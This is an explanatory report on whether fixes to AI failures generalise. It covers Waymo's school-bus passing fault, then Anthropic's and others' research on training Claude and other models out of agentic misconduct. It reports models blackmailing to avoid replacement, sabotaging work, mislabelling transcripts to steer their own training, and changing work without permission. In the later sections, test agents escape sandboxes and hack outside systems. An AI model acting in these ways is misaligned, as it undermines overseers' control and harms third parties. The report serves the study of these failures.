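KataGo's developers couldn't repair the ring weakness until another program found it, but Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had many known failures to learn from. Bus cameras filmed its cars illegally passing stopped school buses, a school district counted the violations, and two federal agencies investigated. The company announced a fix within two months of the first known incident, but the violations continued for at least four months after that.

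### The fault and the fix

American school buses flash red lights and swing out a stop arm, a hinged stop sign, while children get on or off. Other drivers must stop and stay stopped. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car coming out of a side street in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then turned across its front and drove down its whole left side while students were getting off, according to *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, learned of the incident from the media and opened an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought similar earlier incidents were very likely.

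The fullest evidence comes from Austin, Texas, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the district's lawyers to Waymo on 20 November, reports 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children travel to and from school, but Waymo refused.

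Waymo explained the fault in its report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long been programmed to get out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move the car on to clear the way.

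Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company installed new software that prioritized staying stopped for a school bus over moving out of its way. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, but the cars didn't change further because the recall's remedy was the software installed in November. Some critics count the update and the recall as two failed fixes, although both refer to the same software.

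The district's lawyers also complained that five of the 19 violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had told them that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because the cars involved may not have had the new software yet. Hoodline's *austin schools blast waymo after 19 robotaxis blow past buses* (2025) dates the last of the 19 video clips to 14 November, three days before the final cars received the software.

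### The violations that continued

Later violations are harder to dismiss. A district spokesperson, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*, said Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December. In early December, the company tested two cars around seven buses in a district parking lot for four hours. Violations continued afterward, and the total reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

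Waymo said its performance had materially improved since the update, and these counts partly support this. Austin recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to 14 November and about 0.6 a week over the next two months. But those two months included about three weeks of school holidays, and without them the later rate is closer to 0.9. With only five violations in the second period, chance could account for much of the difference.

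The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures but does not regulate, described one of the later incidents in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus that was picking up students. Several other vehicles drove past the bus. The car sent a question to a remote assistant, a Waymo worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car passed while the bus's stop arms were still out.

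The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so the headline in the trade magazine School Bus Fleet, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes too far. The worker's answer was plainly wrong and came just before the car moved, but the board may also ask why the software needed a worker's help with a bus with flashing lights, and why it relied on the answer.

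The last violation with a known date was on 25 March 2026, again in Austin while children were boarding. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus* reports that the NTSB added it to its investigation.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. A recall query is a formal review of whether a recall solved the problem. It can lead to a new or wider recall, but opening one is not a finding that the fix failed. The agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. It will assess the fix and try to determine what caused the later incidents, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

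### Comparison with human drivers

Human drivers pass far more stopped school buses than Waymo's cars do. School Transportation News puts the total for all vehicles in Austin at a little over 7,000, so Waymo's 24 passes were about one in 300. Even in the 12 January incident, people were driving five of the six vehicles that passed the bus.

But there are far more human drivers than robotaxis. Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, attempts a fairer comparison in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin, so its 24 violations come to about 12 per 100 cars. He estimates about one violation per 100 human drivers.

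This comparison is too harsh on Waymo because a robotaxi drives much farther than a private car. In October 2025, NHTSA estimated that Waymo had 2,000 vehicles and drove two million miles a week, which works out to about 1,000 miles per vehicle. A private car that covers 12,000 miles a year averages about 230 miles a week. Adjusting for distance would cut Waymo's rate from 12 times the human rate to about three times, or about four times if the fleet was as large as the recall suggests. These figures are still rough, because some miles, such as those driven on a motorway at midnight, offer no chance to pass a stopped school bus. The best measure would be violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo said in December that its update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*,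 but the recall report gives no rates for Waymo's cars or for human drivers.

Assistant Chief Pickford of Austin's school police said that about 98% of drivers who received one violation in the first semester did not receive a second, and he told The Texas Tribune (2026) that "the Waymos were not learning". The 98% figure doesn't show that the human drivers learned much. If only about one driver in 100 gets a violation, very few would get a second even if the first had no effect. But Pickford was right to treat the robotaxis as one driver, because they run the same software. A fix that worked would have reached all of them within two weeks, which is a large advantage over correcting thousands of people one at a time.

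Waymo's general safety record looks much better, at least by the company's own figure. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said in December 2025 that its cars had about 92% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. He also said that none of the Austin bus incidents had involved a collision (Claims Journal, *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps*, 2026). In a separate incident in January, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB.

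A robotaxi can have a low crash rate and still have a serious fault around school buses. Passing a stopped bus without hitting anyone doesn't raise the crash rate, and encounters with stopped buses are a small part of all driving, much as waterbirds on land were a small part of the Waterbirds pictures. Someone choosing between a Waymo and a human driver for an ordinary trip should care mostly about the overall crash rate, but a school district has good reason to care about how the cars behave around buses.

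Koopman also objects that most of Waymo's 100 million miles were driven on older software and may not show how safe the current version is. Waymo's own account supports him on school buses, since the fault appeared only with the August release. His objection is weaker for crashes in general, because the crash record spans many releases and would look worse if updates had often made the cars dangerous. Still, the school bus case is some evidence against Leike's argument that AI systems change gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace, because one change to how the cars made predictions turned an old feature into a hazard across the whole fleet within weeks.

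### Applying the four tests

Whether the observed failure has gone away depends on which months one looks at. It had not gone away by January. NHTSA says most incidents came after the fix, but the monthly rate may still have fallen, because the faulty software was in wide use for only about two months before the fix and the period since then is much longer. Suppose that 40% of the incidents came in those two months and 60% came later. If the later ones were spread over eight months of school, the monthly rate fell by more than 60%. If they had all happened by the end of March, it fell by only 25%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot calculate the actual change because NHTSA has kept the total confidential. The agency must also be counting incidents beyond Austin's published list, since most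 of the violations on that list came before the fix.

Waymo's statement about citations is better evidence that the problem has shrunk. At the rate Austin recorded in autumn 2025, there would have been about 30 citations in that city alone during the roughly 20 weeks of school between late March and early November 2026. Going from 30 to none would be a real improvement, even though a few incidents would probably escape notice. A citation requires a camera or a witness, and the first event on Waymo's own list did not lead to one. If the failure has gone, the November software is probably not the only reason, since violations continued for four months after Waymo installed it.

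The November fix did badly on the test of held-out failures, and the evidence suggests that it was narrow. It addressed one cause of the violation, in which a car stops and then moves off because its software determines that it is in the way. On 12 January the car committed the same violation for a different reason, because its software was uncertain about the bus's signals and a person gave it a wrong answer. Koopman argues that Waymo's explanation never covered all the incidents, because in many of the videos the car doesn't visibly stop or even slow down. He is partly supported by the citation counts. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, although Austin alone had counted 20 by the start of December, and Waymo's report does not account for the others.

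It isn't known whether the cars had learned a shortcut. The district's head of transportation said that they treat a school bus like a stop sign, which would fit a learned rule of "stop, then go" that works at ordinary stop signs but fails at the ones on buses. Koopman suspects that Waymo has moved towards end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained system handles everything from the sensors to the steering, and he expects such systems to struggle with unusual situations like this one. He presents this as speculation, and in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* he says that the root cause is unknown. Waymo describes a conflict between two functions of its software, which could happen with or without a learned shortcut. The case shows that a repair can pass a company's own validation and still fall short on the road, but it can't show that the failures had the same origin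 as those of the CoinRun agents or the bird classifiers. The NTSB's final report may settle the matter. Koopman expects such a report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean 2027 or early 2028.

It is also unknown whether the fix made the cars drive worse in other situations. The fix limited the feature that made them move out of the way, so an obvious check would be whether they now block buses or ambulances more often. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo issued the recall in June 2026. No evidence connects the construction zone problem to the school bus software.

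Waymo had a fix in every car 56 days after the first known event. The last dated violation came six months after the first event, and NHTSA opened its review of the fix almost a year after Waymo had finished installing it. Finding out whether the fix worked took much longer than writing and installing it, even in a city with a camera on every school bus. In Atlanta, Koopman notes, reports depended on somebody happening to see a violation.

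## Claude and the blackmail tests

Outsiders can judge Waymo's repair only by counting later violations. Anthropic has published far more about a repair to its Claude models, including the attempts that failed. In 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 nearly always resorted to blackmail when that looked like the only way to avoid being replaced. Claude Opus 4.5, released about six months later, showed no such behaviour on the same family of tests. Anthropic compared several kinds of training and measured how far each generalised beyond its own examples, so this is probably the best-documented repair of alignment behaviour.

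### The 2025 tests

Anthropic described the blackmail in its safety report on Claude Opus 4, and Nolan covered it in the press on 23 May 2025 in *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair to avoid being shut down*. The researchers placed the model in a fictional company and gave it access to internal emails. The emails showed that the company was about to replace the model and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model's instructions encouraged it to think about long-term consequences. The scenario left it two real options, accepting the replacement or threatening to expose the affair.

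Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, which Anthropic called extremely contrived, most of the models took actions that led to an executive's death.

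These rates don't predict how often models would cause harm in ordinary use, because Anthropic built the scenarios to force a choice between failure and harm. A real agent could usually object, ask somebody or find another way. Still, models from different companies misbehaved in the same way, so the cause was probably something their training methods had in common.

### Why the models did it

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe how Anthropic looked for the cause. They considered three explanations:

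1. Safety training had accidentally rewarded this kind of behaviour.
2. Training for other abilities had produced it as a side effect.
3. Safety training had left a gap, where the model fell back on what it had learned from its original training text.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. The vast majority of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations, with no examples of the model using tools to act. That had been enough while people mostly used Claude for chat, but the blackmail tests had the model handling a company's emails on its own.

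A model can give good answers about ethics and then behave badly. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) point out how much answering test questions differs from acting as an agent. A typical test question describes a dilemma in a paragraph and asks the model to choose an answer. An agent may meet the same dilemma in one line of an email, among messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. It can also do far more than pick an option, and nobody has told it that the situation is about ethics. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that their evidence is preliminary, but Anthropic's diagnosis fits their argument well.

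Kutasov's team suspects that the model fell back on ideas about how AIs behave that it had learned partly from science fiction, where AIs often turn on people. In a test that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, it misbehaved fairly often under its own name, but much more often when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Safety training had apparently tied good conduct to the Claude character, and the model partly dropped that character when it took the scenario for a story.

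The evidence against the second explanation is weaker. Kutasov and colleagues found that misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning, which suggests that this training was not the source. However, their experiment used only training tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it doesn't rule out tasks that teach coding or mathematics as the source. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions. During that training, scores improved on the other chat-based alignment tests but not on a version of the blackmail test.

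### Training on similar dilemmas

Anthropic first tried training on situations like the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of dilemmas in which an AI had a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as sabotaging a rival system. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the AI turned down the opportunity. They then measured its average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing somebody for a crime. The rate fell only from 22% to 15%. (The 96% figure above is for a different model and for blackmail alone.)

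This is a poor result, since every transcript showed the right choice in a situation much like the tests. The responses tended to ignore the unethical option without explaining what was wrong with it. To get better responses, the researchers gave the model extra instructions when it wrote them. They got the best results by instructing it to be open about uncertainty, and to object to rules it found unjust while leaving the decision to people. They removed the instructions before training, so that the model learned to respond this way without them. The misbehaviour rate fell to about 3%.

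They then tried training data that looked much less like the tests. In the "difficult advice" data, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. Nobody threatens the AI, and it has no tools to misuse. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network the automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The AI discusses what went wrong in an earlier outage and suggests ways to speed up approval, but leaves the people responsible to choose the limit.

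The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Further training | Amount | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, AI declines | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, AI also explains its values | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
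| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The advice data therefore worked as well as 28 times as much data resembling the tests. The three models trained on dilemmas like the tests or on advice also went through an older version of Anthropic's automated audit, which covers a wider range of misconduct. The model trained on advice scored best overall.

Much of this depended on having Claude revise its responses when preparing the data. After drafting each response, Claude reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should behave, and rewrote the response to fit the constitution better. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, almost as high as with no extra training.

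Kutasov's team concludes that the reasons in a response matter more than the action it demonstrates. The results fit that view but don't establish it, because the added instructions and the rewriting could also have made the responses more careful, more honest or longer.

The advice data was also less independent of the tests than it looks. Generating it began with a summary of the problem, which was that the model would take extreme action to advance its interests. Claude then listed relevant principles from the constitution and wrote scenarios to test them. Because the researchers had this failure in mind, the blackmail tests were not fully held out. The wider audit is better evidence that the fix was general.

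### Documents and stories

Another approach was to change what the model expected of AIs before it learned to hold conversations. Kutasov and colleagues trained base models on generated blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution. They added fictional stories about AIs that behave well. In some, the narrator describes how an AI sets boundaries or stays calm in a hard conversation. The stories did not target blackmail or the other test scenarios.

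A large set of documents with an emphasis on such stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate series of experiments, the rate was still falling at 350 million tokens, the largest amount tested, so more documents might have cut it further. Converting the documents into conversations made them less effective at teaching the constitution's contents. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas conversations mainly teach them how to use what they know.

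This fix generalized further than most fixes for image classifiers. CLIP needed drawings in its training data to do well on drawings, but these models blackmailed people less after training on stories that had nothing to do with blackmail. Language models may have an advantage here because they have already learned a great deal about people and morality, as Garriga-Alonso argued. The documents mainly had to change the model's predictions about what an AI would do, and didn't have to teach it what blackmail is or why people object to it.

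With documents and stories alone, though, the blackmail rate was still nearly one in five. Anthropic combined them with better example conversations and more varied reinforcement learning. The researchers varied the reinforcement learning by adding descriptions of irrelevant tools to ordinary chat tasks. This improved behaviour in the tests by a small but significant amount, which suggests that variety helps here, as it did when vision-language models were trained on many misleading cues at once. In experiments on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents also persisted through reinforcement learning.

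### Two models that scored near zero

Anthropic trained only two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the dilemmas that resembled the tests. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, four months after the blackmail results became public, and its blackmail rate was near zero. Opus 4.5, which came out in November and was not trained on those dilemmas, had a rate of 0%. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have found Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 almost equally safe.

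Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5 or the two later Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training data. A likely reason is that the training dilemmas all had the same structure, with a strong goal, a tempting shortcut and an AI free to take it. A model could fit all of them by learning to decline the shortcut in such scenes, without becoming more trustworthy in other situations. That part of the training was what this report calls a narrow repair.

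The training also made the test less informative. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it hides misconduct without removing much of it. Leike had counted Sonnet 4.5 among the successes because it did better on automated audits, but Kutasov's team found that training on the dilemmas alone did not improve results on held-out audits. Sonnet 4.5's improvement presumably came from other changes to its training.

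Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 differ in many ways besides this one dataset, which weakens the comparison between released models. The experiments on Sonnet 4 are cleaner because each version started from the same model, and they show an effect in the same direction. The blackmail scenario became famous, so later models may recognise it as a test. The Sonnet 4 experiments avoid this problem because the model had completed its original training before Anthropic published its study of the 16 models.

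Kutasov's team states several limits to its results. The methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. The researchers worked mostly with small and medium-sized models and don't fully understand why the documents help. Even Opus 4.5 gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and when asked what it believed itself, which suggests that training had not completely merged the two. The team's audits also can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to take catastrophic action.

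### Model spec midtraining

Kutasov and two colleagues also worked on *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which tested the document method on models that anyone can download. The study adds a stage between a model's original training and its fine-tuning, in which the model trains on documents that discuss its model spec, a description of how it should behave, such as Claude's constitution. This stage is meant to address the problem behind Alice's flights, where the same examples fit more than one rule.

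The first demonstration of the effect used cheese preferences. Two copies of a small Llama model were trained on different documents. One set attributed certain preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed them to a liking for American things. Both copies were then trained on identical conversations about cheese, and the documents determined which rule each copy learned from them. Afterwards, the copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

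The researchers then used a spec that explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends don't justify harmful means. They tested two Qwen models as company email agents that learn they may be replaced and are given a chance to do harm. The example conversations included the reasoning behind each answer.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
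| Example conversations only | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5% | 7% |

The example conversations were short and involved no tools, so the improvement carried over to a very different setting. This is less surprising than the effect of Claude's stories, because the documents discussed the motive that the tests exploit. With enough example conversations, Qwen3 also got close to zero without the documents. The main benefit of the documents for that model was that it needed only about a tenth as many conversations to reach the same result.

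OpenAI's experiment had a much less encouraging result. Its researchers trained one copy of a model on 340 million tokens of documents in which fictional AIs behave well, and another copy on documents in which AIs behave badly. The copies differed as expected on multiple-choice questions close to the documents, but they differed clearly on only two of seven broader chat tests. The copy trained on good examples blackmailed less, but the copy trained on bad examples did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Their average scores on agent tests did not differ significantly.

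Differences in training could explain why the two studies seem to conflict. OpenAI deliberately did no safety training after training on the documents, and in the Qwen experiments neither documents nor conversations alone came close to the result of combining them. OpenAI's documents also described fictional AIs and included no spec for the model itself. Documents may help mainly by guiding what a model learns from later examples. If so, they would do little without those examples.

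### When later training pulls the other way

Real training data is never perfectly consistent, so a useful repair has to work despite some contrary examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. The AI could either follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest voyages that year, or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained one model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest crew. When they later gave it cases where the two choices differed, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

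They repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) changed to favour the cheapest crew over the charter's choice. The model then followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still explained and endorsed the charter about as well as before, so an audit based only on questions would have missed the change.

The result is not so strange, because "pick the cheapest crew" was correct in every example in the altered data, while the charter was wrong in 2% of them. The other 98% fit both rules. The same effect helped the developers in CoinRun, where moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to correct most of the agents' mistakes. A few examples that distinguish between two rules can influence training more than a huge number that fit both, whichever rule they support. This is worrying for alignment because training tasks that accidentally reward cheating are also examples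 of this kind.

Baines and colleagues also repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 with their own version of the contrary data. The model misbehaved 6% of the time with no contrary examples, 31% when 2% of the examples were contrary, and 67%, its original rate, when 20% were. The documents still helped at 2%, since the rate without them was 65%. Qwen3 was less sensitive and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were contrary.

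In another experiment, the documents covered seven rules of the charter, but the later examples demonstrated only five. On the other two rules, the documents raised the larger model's success rate from 19% to 53% and a smaller model's from 26% to 37%. These gains were real but unreliable, and they shrank when the researchers also removed worked examples of those two rules from the documents. Developers most need this kind of generalization for situations they can't demonstrate. The researchers note that they ran most conditions only once, and that AI companies may have better methods than the public ones used in the experiments.

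Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, applied stronger pressure. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with rules such as avoiding harm and never gaming an evaluation. Then they used reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking those rules. In one case, they rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

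After 60 steps of this training, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests in a separate test, compared with 60% for the models with a constitution. By 120 steps there was little difference, so the constitution had only delayed the change. It did affect the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. The reasoning included an argument that the rules didn't apply in 92% of the harmful answers from models with a constitution, compared with 34% of those from the original model. One such argument was that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon".

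Some of the good training survived in areas the new rewards did not cover. After learning to cheat on coding tasks, the models with a constitution still cheated about half as often as the original model on unrelated written tasks. But keeping some reward for following the constitution in conversations did not reduce cheating in coding. Anthropic had found the same gap between talking and acting in Claude 4.

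Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave reasons for their rules with one that gave none, and found little difference. This counts against Anthropic's claim about the value of reasons, but not decisively, because one version derived the rules from American interests and another said only that the constitution required them. Neither is much like an ethical explanation. In the Qwen experiments, explaining the values behind rules did help, but so did adding more detailed rules. Explanations were better at reducing one fault, in which a model twists its own safety rules to justify harm. On Qwen2.5, explanations cut the rate of this fault from 20% to 2%, while detailed rules cut it to 12%.

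These experiments used far smaller models than Claude and rewarded bad behaviour more directly than any company would intend to. By contrast, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behaviour in areas outside the training and under adversarial pressure.

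### How far harmful training spreads

Researchers have studied how harmful training generalizes even more closely than how good training does. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad data makes it misbehave much more widely. The first example came from training a model to write insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when asked for ways to make money quickly.

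The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside the model that had become stronger. Amplifying one of these, which they named the "toxic persona", could produce bad behaviour in the normal model, and suppressing it could reduce bad behaviour in the altered models. Fine-tuning on only 200 harmless examples also completely removed the misbehaviour from a model that had been trained on insecure code.

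If bad training really switches a model to a different character, its effects could show up almost anywhere. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the spread is more limited and predictable. They tested this in four steps:

1. They ran a model on the harmful training prompts before any harmful training, recorded its internal activity and averaged it.
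2. They did the same for each of 822 ordinary user prompts and measured how far each one lay from that average.
3. They trained the model on the harmful data.
4. They had another model score how harmful its answers to the 822 prompts were.

Prompts further from the training data drew less harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, where −1 is a perfect negative correlation and 0 is none. Before the harmful training, it was close to zero. The researchers grouped the prompts and reported the layer of each network with the strongest correlation, so predictions for a single prompt would probably be less accurate. The same harmful content caused about half as much misbehaviour, on average, when it was presented as computer code instead of advice.

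If good training spreads in the same way, developers could measure which situations lie far from their safety data and test those most heavily. That is still a guess, because this study covered only harmful training. The advice data for Claude worked well despite looking very different from the blackmail tests. This doesn't necessarily contradict the guess, because Anthropic judged the difference by how the situations look to people. Inside the network, two ethical dilemmas may be close together even if one is a conversation and the other involves tools.

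### New failures in newer models

A year after the original tests, some of the same researchers tested newer models for other failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put the models into simulated jobs and ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, an AI company planned an experiment that the model had objected to on ethical grounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of its 20 runs. Five Claude models never secretly sabotaged it in their 100 combined runs, but in 39 of those runs they blocked or changed the work without permission and then told the team.

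In another scenario, a company founder asked for help that amounted to covering up fraud. The Claude models altered records in 14 of 100 runs, compared with 105 of 160 for models from other companies. The researchers developed the scenarios by trial and error against particular models, so these figures are not a fair ranking. But they used a Claude model for much of that work on the fraud scenario, which if anything should have made Claude look worse.

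Claude did much worse as a judge of other models. Developers often use one model to label another's behaviour and then train on the labels. Lynch and colleagues gave Claude models transcripts in which an AI had refused an instruction, for example to help run a surveillance system, and asked whether the AI had complied. The correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers also told the models in the prompt that transcripts with this label would serve as examples of what future models should not do.

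Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the prompt reversed the consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the rates fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. The transcripts were the same, so the models were evidently choosing labels for their effect on training. Some wrote this in their reasoning. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, mostly because the model declined to give a label, which Claude's constitution allows. Several Claude models still gave some wrong labels when they had an explicit option to decline.

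Models from other companies gave wrong labels in at most 14.4% of cases, but the researchers had chosen transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Other models might have given more wrong labels on other subjects.

This looks like a held-out failure of the same broad kind as blackmail. In both, the model works against the people in charge to protect either itself or behaviour it treats as right. The motive in the labelling tests is more sympathetic, but developers can't safely train on labels that a model has changed to steer the training. The repair may even have made this failure worse, since Anthropic had taught its models to give more weight to ethics when deciding how to act. Lynch and colleagues did not run the labelling test on Claude Opus 4, the model from the original tests. Doing so would help show whether the failure existed before the repair.

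## AI agents that broke into real systems in 2026

After the repairs of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 no longer blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's tests. But in 2026, other Claude models did real damage by breaking into the systems of outside organisations. Models from OpenAI, Meta and Google also attacked real targets. Testers had asked the models to hack something as part of cybersecurity tests, but the models attacked people and companies who had no part in the tests.

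Most of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a target machine and retrieve hidden text called the flag. In the Claude cases, the testers had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the model's training was the main restraint.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents it had found by searching 141,006 test runs. Its fuller study in September, *An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents*, added a fourth. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. The instructions didn't say which systems the model could attack, so no model broke an explicit rule about targets.

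In the earliest incident, in January, an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the task, but the command to do so didn't work. It tried seven more times, and between attempts it broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information.

Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Its reasoning described the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise. The model attacked the company in four runs, and in the most aggressive one it downloaded user records and deleted an account.

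An internal research model lost its target when the test automatically shut the machine down. After long deliberation, it concluded that the internet it could reach was a sealed copy, and it broke into a third party's system. It stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the transcript from the same moment, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

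Claude Mythos 5, released in June, went furthest. It published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. The repository removed the package within an hour. Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to inspect them.

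The models did stay within some limits. Each worked alone, pursued only its assigned task and did not try to hide its actions. Nothing suggests that they were protecting themselves, as the models in the blackmail tests apparently were.

### The British test and the Hugging Face incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in July. It had deliberately given the models internet access and had not told them to avoid using it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to approve it. The attempt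 caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026).

The testers had accidentally set tasks with no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme methods. They also hadn't told the models to leave outsiders alone. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, AISI said that with alignment-trained models "it was not clear that such instructions were necessary".

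The OpenAI case also became public in July. A test agent escaped from its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and got into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) lists this among the incidents in which developers had asked a model only to complete a cybersecurity test.

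In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, an article for the security firm Sophos, McKerchar argues that the OpenAI incident was mainly a failure of containment, and he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's incidents. He is right that better isolation would have prevented them, and Anthropic agrees. But containment can't explain why some models stopped at a real target and others didn't.

Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. Researchers gave the model a task it couldn't complete honestly and told it that exploiting an unrelated weakness wouldn't count. None of Anthropic's released models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs. Rewarding a model for cheating can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, although the experiment doesn't establish that it did so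 at OpenAI.

### What the developers think went wrong

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that their targets were simulated. In September, it withdrew that claim and identified two faults in the models. The first was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. The second was recklessness, which means being willing to continue a task even when that could cause harm.

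The evidence for biased reasoning is fairly strong for Mythos 5, which could recognise signs that a system was real but rarely did so during the task. Anthropic took the results the model had received from the systems it contacted and showed them one at a time to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly treated a result as real in only 1% of its actions.

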